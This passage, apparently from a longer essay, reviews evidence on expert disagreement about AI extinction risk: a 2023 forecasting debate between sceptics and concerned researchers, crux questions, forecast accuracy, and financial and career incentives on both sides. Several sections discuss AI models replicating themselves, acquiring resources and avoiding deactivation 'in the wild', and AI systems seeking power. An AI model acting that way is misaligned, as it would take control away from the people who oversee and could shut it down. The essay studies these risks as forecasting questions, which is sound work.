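Readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants might never have encountered the arguments before, and that even the "AI experts" might include people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. He admitted that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI was hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them. The institute says its specialists included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but it designed a second study around the complaints.

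### The debate of 2023

For that study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had explained their low forecasts well. They recruited 11 concerned participants by starting with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and then searching more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

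The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The two groups argued in an online forum for eight weeks. Each participant also had a call every fortnight with someone from the other camp, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

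The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Individual estimates varied much more than the medians suggest. By the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) gave nearly the same estimate.

The debate achieved even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited how governments and the public were responding to the newly released GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about a consideration on the sceptics' side, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

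The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). It tested four possible explanations for the gap: that the groups didn't understand each other, that they disagreed about what would happen by 2030, that they disagreed about what would happen in the longer run, and that they had different worldviews.

### Whether the groups understood each other

After the debate, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. The concerned group listed the same points when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics could likewise explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to cut corners.

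This is close to Caplan's ideological Turing test, except that the researchers compared the lists instead of having a judge pick out the impostors. The lists differed on one argument, that a danger this large deserves precautions even if it is improbable. Sceptics often named it as one of the best arguments on the other side. The concerned group mentioned it much less, presumably because people who think a disaster fairly likely don't need an argument about improbable ones.

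A few participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding moderate. That seems fair, because someone can summarise an argument correctly without appreciating why others find it persuasive. Karger replies that critics can always ask for more engagement, and that he sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not.

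### The best shared crux

If the groups disagreed about the near future, some event before 2030 should settle much of the argument. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants said how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened.

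The question that would bring the two camps closest together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

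| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Combining Blake's and Yael's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that the evaluators find these abilities. The expected gap is therefore a little under 22 points (22% of 30.3 plus 78% of 19.2), about one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure the researchers prefer, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

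A dramatic event can be a crux and still push the two sides further apart. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If 2030 arrived without such a finding, their views would move closer, because Yael would become a little less worried. Blake's response is unusually small for a sceptic. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities, a tenfold increase, but gave the event only a 1% chance.

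That 5% doesn't prove the participants were stubborn. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give herself at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%, and no question can look very informative to her in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested the questions one at a time, so their results don't show how a sceptic would respond if several surprising things happened together.

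For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference. One explained that if these researchers hadn't convinced him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds. The sceptics would instead respond if superforecasters changed their minds. This is an example of Elga's problem of Ann and Beth, because each camp has decided whose judgement to trust before seeing the evidence.

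The METR question is still open as of October 2026. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged the model unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which requires much the same three abilities. AI systems have improved a lot since then. The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant, but breaking into a system is different from paying for your own servers and keeping them running despite attempts to shut them down.

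The wording may also cause trouble before 2030, because it isn't clear what kind of evasion the question requires. A program might avoid deactivation by renting space from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives when another is switched off. Breaking into a guarded data centre and hiding there would be far harder. One sceptic, James, thought a "yes" might mean that models could only just do these things, and expected it to lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants agreed with him about the safeguards. A clear warning in time to act would reassure them, which helps explain why the median concerned participant would still be at 25% after a "yes".

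### The next thousand years

Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

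The sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks might be important and stay with humans for a long time, as they have in driving. They also expected robots to lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance to a future in which people develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

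| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The two groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years. Many people whom Hale would have counted as rejecting the arguments seem to accept that AI could go terribly wrong, and mainly reject the claim that it will happen this century. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. A government that believed the sceptics would still need to prepare a good deal, though it would have more time.

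The two groups agree less than you might think from the 30% and 40% figures, though, because the list includes outcomes much milder than extinction. They remained far apart on extinction itself, at least for this century. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000 either, and two groups that know almost nothing about a period may both choose a middling number for it.

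Karger concludes that misunderstanding and different expectations for 2030 don't explain the gap, but finds significant evidence for the other two explanations. The two sides' worldviews differed, for example, on how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

### What it means that the sceptics held firm

The study makes it hard to claim that these 11 people disagreed with the concerned group only because no one had explained the arguments to them. They did the reading, questioned specialists, spent two working weeks on the subject and could state the other side's case. Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement doesn't fit them.

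It may not fit other sceptics. The researchers chose people because they disagreed and could explain why, so the study can't be used to estimate how common informed sceptics are. The concerned side came largely from one funder's network, where people often share sources and have heard the same arguments many times. Most of the sceptics weren't AI specialists. One of them, forecasting the price of computing power, said he was "completely outside" his area of expertise. Superforecasters have a relevant skill, but they have to rely on people like Maria Lund, who wasn't in the study, to know what training does to an AI system's goals.

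The sceptics had plenty of room to become more worried without joining the other camp. Someone who starts at 0.1% and finds serious holes in her earlier thinking can easily end up at 2% or 3%, but the median sceptic didn't. A concerned expert might object that people who had already heard the case and found it weak were bound to still find it weak eight weeks later. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament hadn't moved much either, and nobody had picked them for their opinions about AI.

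The superforecasters in the 2022 study were not selected for scepticism, but they had dozens of other questions to answer and may have learned little about AI. The sceptics in the 2023 study learned a lot about AI but had been chosen for their scepticism. A study that gave randomly chosen superforecasters 80 hours of the same material would be much better evidence than either.

Even so, Hale can learn something from the sceptics not changing their minds. Suppose that sound arguments would raise such a group's median estimate above 1% in 40% of debates, and unsound ones in 20%. The median would then stay below 1% in 60% of debates if the arguments are sound and 80% if they are not, so this result is 1.33 times as likely if they are unsound. That is weak evidence against the arguments, and the 40% and 20% are only guesses.

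If Hale counts one group's firmness as evidence, he has to count the other's too. The concerned group also heard eight weeks of objections from capable people, and their median fell only from 25% to 20%. Measured in odds, the two medians moved by similar amounts, with the sceptics' rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter.

Academics who work with a scientific opponent also often change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had done such a study whether either side had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers usually had new data, while the AI risk debaters mostly had arguments and discussion with each other.

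### Which side predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published its analysis as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
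|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the specialists in 2030. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, which would be overwhelming if the results were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The specialists deserve credit for underestimating that improvement by less.

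The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Different specialists may have led on different topics, but as a group they expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and it happened only in AI.

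Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had predicted no change or assumed that current trends would continue. That was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

For Hale, the most important finding is that forecasting accuracy had almost no relationship with views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, and Hale would have had a reason to follow the best quarter if it had been much more or much less worried than the worst.

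This doesn't rule out a connection between risk estimates and accuracy about AI in particular. Very few of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with understanding language models. More AI questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

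Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 on benchmarks such as MATH, but sources disagree about which group did worst. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and kept doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. But the sentence it quotes in support says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected, so the first account looks more reliable.

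Forecasters may also be getting better at predicting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, a test of hacking skills called Cybench, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Hale therefore shouldn't raise their forecasts by a fixed amount on the assumption that they will always underestimate AI.

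### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Concerned experts have track records too. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who takes AI risk seriously himself, examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel thought that many people in his circle were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism, partly because they didn't know about Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

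Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and probably to destroy humanity. A little later he thought his small institute had a real chance of building transformative AI by around the same date. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small project might leap far ahead of everyone else without much computing power. The leading systems have instead come from several large companies that use enormous amounts of computing power.

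Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out failures rather than giving a full record. The earliest predictions date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and few people would want to be judged on what they believed at that age. Yudkowsky also deserves credit for worrying about AI when almost nobody else did. One of his later successes was a forecast he made before the tournament began, which gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That was about twice the estimate of Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, and seven times the superforecasters' estimate.

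An opponent could compile a similar list for most prominent people in the dispute, including LeCun. Such lists are weak evidence because the compiler chooses what to include. The tournament is a fairer test, since everybody answered the same questions and nobody could leave out the embarrassing ones afterwards. Garfinkel's review gives Hale a good reason not to rely on Yudkowsky's confidence. It is much weaker evidence against the risk arguments themselves, which many people with better records also accept.

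Yudkowsky's record, like the specialists' results on hydrogen, suggests a tendency to expect dramatic technological change. People with this tendency will do well when such change happens, so an observer who looks only at AI between 2022 and 2025 may mistake the tendency for insight. The superforecasters may tend to expect too little change, which helped them on carbon capture and hurt them on AI.

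### How far accuracy about capabilities supports a risk estimate

Lund reached her 1% by giving the four premises probabilities of 80%, 50%, 25% and 10% and multiplying them. If AI progress convinces her to raise the first, on capability, to 100%, her estimate of the risk goes up to 1.25%. She could have been wrong about every benchmark of the past four years and still have good reasons for the other three numbers.

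Faster progress could also raise those numbers by leaving society less time to respond. If Lund doubled her fourth figure to 20% as well, she would get 2.5%. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel also gave a higher risk if AI advanced quickly by 2030. So a sceptic who relied on slow progress should have become more worried since 2022, and Hale can fairly ask her whether she has.

The sceptics in the 2023 debate mostly hadn't relied on AI progress being slow. They thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that AI would reach a set standard in coding by 2030, and twice as likely that it would solve novel mathematical problems. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% whether or not AI met the coding standard, and at 0.12% if it solved the mathematical problems and 0.10% if it didn't. Concerned experts can't expect to win the argument by being right about those capabilities,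 because the sceptics thought both at least as likely.

Predictions about how AI systems and institutions behave would test the later premises more directly. In 2023 the concerned group gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system worth at least $10 million after it had sought power, while the sceptics gave 5%. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10%, so on this question the concerned experts expected more from society.

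## Checking for financial and career incentives on both sides

Maria Lund's employer pays her well, partly in shares, to build language models. She chooses her own research problems, and colleagues respect her for the models she has built. If governments took the risk arguments seriously enough to stop AI development, she would lose most of this. Peter Hale therefore wonders whether she would have put the risk at 1% no matter how good the arguments were.

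According to the incentive explanation of scepticism, experts' salaries, shares, research freedom and professional standing depend on AI development continuing, so some of them would reject the risk arguments even if the arguments were sound. This explanation doesn't assume that they are sound. Hale can find out who pays Lund without first deciding who is right about AI, so Lund's pay is the kind of independent fact that Christensen's rule requires.

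### Four ways an interest can produce sceptics

Some experts may say things they don't believe, and one tobacco industry case came close to this. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) reconstructs the case from company documents and court testimony. In 1983 and 1986, an advertising association published reports, edited by a marketing professor, which concluded that advertising bans had not significantly reduced tobacco consumption. British American Tobacco had secretly written them, and an industry lobby group helped arrange for the professor to present the findings to the US Congress. The professor may still have agreed with every word, so Hale would need more evidence than this before calling an AI sceptic dishonest.

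An interest can also change an expert's sincere beliefs through motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by what one wants to be true. Lund might search hard for the flaw in an argument that threatens her work, but accept a reassuring argument after a single reading. An anonymous survey might reveal what a dishonest expert really believes, but it wouldn't change Lund's answer, because she already gives her honest opinion.

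An interest may also affect who takes the job without changing anyone's mind. If 30 of the 100 graduates who could work for Lund's company are worried about extinction, and 20 of those refuse to apply, only 10 of the remaining 80 are worried. The share has fallen from 30% to 12.5% before anyone starts work. Each employee's opinion may be honest and well founded, but the proportion of sceptics at the company is a poor guide to the proportion in the profession. Selection can also work the other way, because some people join AI companies hoping to make the technology safer.

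Employees who come to doubt that their work is safe may also keep quiet, for fear of losing a promotion or their colleagues' trust. Hale would then hear only from those who are not worried. He can learn something about the employees who keep quiet from people who have left, since those who have left have less reason to be careful.

### How much funding affects research in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of interests on experts' conclusions. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study was meant to test. Barnes and Bero then checked which authors had taken tobacco money or participated in industry-sponsored activities. Thirty-nine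 reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with industry links wrote 29 of those.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reports that 94% of reviews by industry-linked authors found no harm, compared with 13% of other reviews. It also mistakenly says that industry-linked reviews were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. The 88 is an odds ratio, adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Going by the percentages, industry-linked reviews were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

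Since passive smoking is harmful, these percentages show how often each group rejected a sound conclusion. Industry-linked authors rejected it 94% of the time. Even if they always rejected unsound conclusions, they would be only 1.07 times as likely to reject an unsound conclusion as a sound one, so a reader in 1995 could have ignored their rejection almost completely. For authors without industry links, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7.5, so a rejection from one of them could have been quite strong evidence.

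Company money has a much smaller effect on drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence for the second figure as low quality.

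The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues think the bias enters in ways the checks don't catch. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival. Some of the difference could also be innocent, if companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

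Partial industry funding seems to matter less than full funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry paid for alone and 80% of those it co-funded. By contrast, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding source and conclusions in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. But conclusions were positive in 80% of the industry-sponsored trials and 64% of those with declared funding from elsewhere, a ratio of 1.26. That ratio is close to the Cochrane figures, and with only 11 trials in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

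### What the medical evidence says about AI experts

The medical studies show that a conflict of interest can affect the conclusions of qualified researchers, even when their methods look sound. The effect was largest for review articles, where authors decide which studies to believe, and much smaller for trials, where the data limit what anyone can conclude. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 depends on judgement even more than a review article does, so conflicts of interest could affect it a lot.

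The comparison with tobacco and drug research is limited in several ways. Tobacco companies had a direct stake in the question those reviews addressed, whereas Lund's employer pays her to build models and may not know or care what she thinks about extinction. Analysts could measure the effect of funding in medicine because most drug trials have declared funding sources and many have similar designs. AI experts mostly give their opinions in interviews and surveys, and outsiders often can't see what shares they own. Even within medicine, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effect of funding on basic science.

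Scientists also have plenty of evidence about passive smoking apart from those reviews, so they know which group of authors was wrong. If AI company employees and university researchers disagreed about the risk, Hale could not tell from that alone which group to trust. So far the difference looks small. Field's industry respondents were only slightly more likely than his academics to say that people overstate the risks, a far smaller gap than the 94% against 13% in the passive smoking reviews.

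### Money and careers on the concerned side

Safety researchers have interests too, since many depend on donors who think the risk is high. A researcher who decided that the risk was 0.1% would find it harder to justify her next grant application. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was behind both Carlsmith's report and the 2023 debate. Forlini reports that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

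Yann LeCun mentioned that marriage to Forlini, and said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members have long worried about AI. In his Paris lecture he also mentioned Open Philanthropy's role in funding Anthropic, according to Alliancy. These connections are a good reason not to count the views of Carlsmith, Karnofsky and the staff of organisations they fund or work with as independent of one another, but they don't show that any premise is wrong.

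Incentives can also skew opinion on the concerned side in four ways. A researcher might exaggerate the risk to win a grant, or persuade herself that her life's work is urgent. People who aren't worried seldom apply to safety institutes, and an employee who loses confidence in the arguments may keep quiet because her friends work there.

Money is probably the weakest of these motives, because most people who can do technical research on AI safety could earn as much or more by building AI. Status is a more plausible motive, because people who work on AI safety are important within a small community that regards AI as the world's most important problem, and they would lose that status if they changed their minds. The earliest advocates had much less to gain, though, since there were hardly any grants or jobs for people worried about AI when Eliezer Yudkowsky became concerned about it.

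It is easy to invent an incentive for any view. A critic can say that a professor who dismisses the risk is protecting her field, that one who warns about it wants to be on television, and that one who says 5% is trying not to offend anyone. Since the critic could explain any answer this way, these accusations don't show why a professor gave the answer she did. They would also fit people who warn about nuclear war or climate change, or who play them down. An incentive explanation deserves weight only if it predicts something that could turn out to be false, such as a large difference in views between people who have the incentive and people who don't.

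### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics often say that AI companies talk about doom to sell their products. Warning that a product could end civilisation makes it sound very powerful, and could also lead to strict rules that a rich company might meet more easily than its smaller rivals. Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that the companies want attention and are preparing an excuse to give shareholders once they go public. If they miss a financial target, they can say it was because they were saving humanity. He describes their requests for regulation as theatre and thinks they want total control over how they are regulated.

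LeCun disagrees with Jordan, another leading sceptic, who thinks the warnings are a cynical performance. LeCun told Forlini that when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that he thinks Amodei believes what he says.

LeCun has the better case on the commercial point. If the public believed that a product might kill everyone, governments would have a strong reason to ban it. Even milder fears have been expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The officials were reacting to what the models could do, and perhaps would have acted without any warnings from executives, but a company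 that advertises danger to customers risks alarming regulators too.

A company's warning that AI could cause extinction can work as advertising even if nobody takes it literally. A listener who finds extinction too far-fetched to believe may hear only that the product is impressive. That may be why some people find it obvious that such warnings are marketing, since they can't imagine that an executive means them.

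Some of the warnings also came before AI companies had much to advertise. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for the risk, quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, an interviewer asked him how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. For the first year after something like human-level AI, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. A young company does need investors, but warning of human extinction is an odd way to attract them.

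The incentive explanations for the two sides also rest on opposite assumptions. People who say that company researchers deny the risk for money assume that fear of AI is bad for business, while people who say that executives exaggerate it for money assume that fear is good for business. Both assumptions can't be true of the same company and the same warning, but they could be true of different companies. Strict rules on releasing models would hurt a company that gives them away, as Meta did with Llama 2, and might help one that keeps them closed.

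If Hale became sure that an executive was warning people in order to sell a product, he should ignore the executive's opinion, but the arguments for AI risk would be as good as before.

### People who speak against their interest

Courts have long treated a statement that harms the speaker as more believable than one that helps him. Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example in this dispute of someone speaking against his own interest. He left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. A year later he put the existential threat at more than 50%, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

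Hinton gave up less by leaving his job than a younger researcher would have, because he was 75 and had other reasons to retire. His warnings have also brought him a great deal of attention. Still, he had spent decades building neural networks, and he now says his life's work may be a disaster. His departure is also evidence that jobs in the field do keep people quiet. If one of the most secure people in the field felt that his job limited what he could say, junior employees probably feel more constrained.

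Jordan's explanation of Hinton's view has nothing to do with money. He says Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain works, can copy it in silicon, and can combine what all the copies learn until we get superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible, and Hale should judge this as an objection to Hinton's reasoning.

Jordan does suspect the motives of young employees who resign with a public warning. He told Cerf that they know they will attract attention, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. The interviewer had asked about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so Jordan seems to be wrong about the money in Coxon's case. He may be right about the attention, since a resignation can attract it whether or not the employee gives up money.

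Executives' warnings about their own products are harder to interpret. Stuart Russell points out that leaders of companies in the AI race have themselves said it might end in human extinction. But they have kept building, so the warning alone has not put them out of business. Amodei also has an incentive to settle on a middling estimate. If he decided that the risk was negligible, Anthropic would lose much of what distinguishes it from its competitors, and if he decided that it was 90%, he could hardly justify building the technology. A safety researcher at an AI company is in a similar position, because her team has a purpose only if the danger is serious, and her company can defend its work only if the danger is manageable.

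### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) when it launched in July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

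The statement contains no probability, doesn't mention extinction, and doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports it, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also says the letter shows unmistakably that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next, but the signatures can't show that if signing didn't require a particular view of the risks.

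The signatories' published comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and of what humanity must do to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, we should introduce it deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions another Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Lund could have signed for the same reason, even with an estimate of 1%.

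Signing also carried fairly little risk, at least at some companies. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements. A slowdown that applies to every company would also hurt each of them much less than slowing down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, wrote that companies and countries each have an interest in pushing the accelerator "all the way down", even if humanity would be better off going slower. Somebody who believes that can support a shared limit without giving up any competitive advantage.

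Hale can't tell from the signatures what share of employees are worried, because thousands of others may have disagreed, been too busy to sign or never seen the letter. But more than a thousand people who earn their living from AI said under their own names that it might escape human control, which refutes one strong version of the incentive explanation, that such people can't bring themselves to say so. The letter doesn't show whether they would be as open about a 30% chance of extinction.

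### Sceptics who have little to gain

If money from AI companies were the main cause of scepticism, few people who receive none should be sceptics. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates of the risk than the AI specialists did, and forecasters' jobs don't generally depend on whether governments restrict AI. Sceptics also include the philosopher David Thorstad, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made their case from a university.

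Jordan is a professor emeritus at Berkeley and works for Inria, a French public research institute. He told Cerf that businesses may switch to free Chinese models and that OpenAI and Anthropic could collapse, so he is hardly defending the AI companies. He does have some professional interest in the dispute, because his new research post is about markets and learning. He wants people to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon, an approach that gets less attention when public discussion centers on superintelligence. But he warned in 2019, well before he took the post, that the term "artificial intelligence" was misleading people.

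Some university researchers also have ties to companies, because they consult for them or hope to place their students there. People inside the safety community have the clearest reason not to criticise the risk arguments. Katja Grace's list of gaps in those arguments and Ben Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's record therefore deserve extra attention, although neither author dismisses the risk.

Some concerned experts also have little money at stake. Yoshua Bengio had spent his career in a university and had already won the Turing Award when he began to warn about AI. Both views have supporters who would lose little by changing their minds, so incentives can't fully explain either view.

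### Whether LeCun's view followed his employers

LeCun is a useful test because his interests have changed. He joined Facebook in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. Ball, who interviewed him for New York University, reported that he would keep teaching there part-time. He left Meta, as Facebook was by then called, in late 2025. His new firm, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

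His opinion of the danger hardly changed in that time. In early 2014 he said that intelligent machines were clearly a matter of time (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). While at Facebook, he also said that an existential threat wasn't impossible, but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen" (City A.M., *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*). In April 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported his view that robots would not take over any time soon. He later called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Nearly a year after leaving Meta, he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

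This counts against the idea that he was repeating Meta's position, because he could have dropped the view when he left. He also publicly criticised large language models while Meta was investing heavily in them, and he left after the company's priorities had moved away from his kind of research. He probably wasn't choosing his opinions to please Meta.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the earliest interview dates from just after he joined Facebook, so the interviews don't show what he thought before then. Second, although he changed employers, he has had an interest in AI development at each one. Strict limits on AI research would have hurt Meta and would now hurt AMI Labs. He also advises Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared open model, and rules against open release could stop it.

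LeCun now has a stake in one of his technical claims. Cyprus Mail (2026) describes the funding of AMI Labs as a test of his belief that language models fall short of human reasoning. If language models can match it, his company loses its main advantage. He held that belief before the company existed, so the company can't have caused it, but he now has much more to lose by giving it up. This is a reason for Hale to be more careful with LeCun's current statements about the limits of language models than with those he made at Meta.

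### Two questions to ask about any expert

Hale can ask the same questions about a sceptic and a concerned expert:

1. Would this person lose or gain by changing their mind? He should count standing and friendships as well as money, and consider a change in either direction.
2. Did the view come before the interest? An old interview or blog post is better evidence than what the expert now remembers.

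A financial or career interest that someone acquired after forming a view can't have created the view, though it may make the view harder to abandon. The view may also be why the person took the job. In that case, Hale can take the person's opinion seriously but shouldn't treat their workplace as a sample of the field, since their colleagues may have joined for the same reason.

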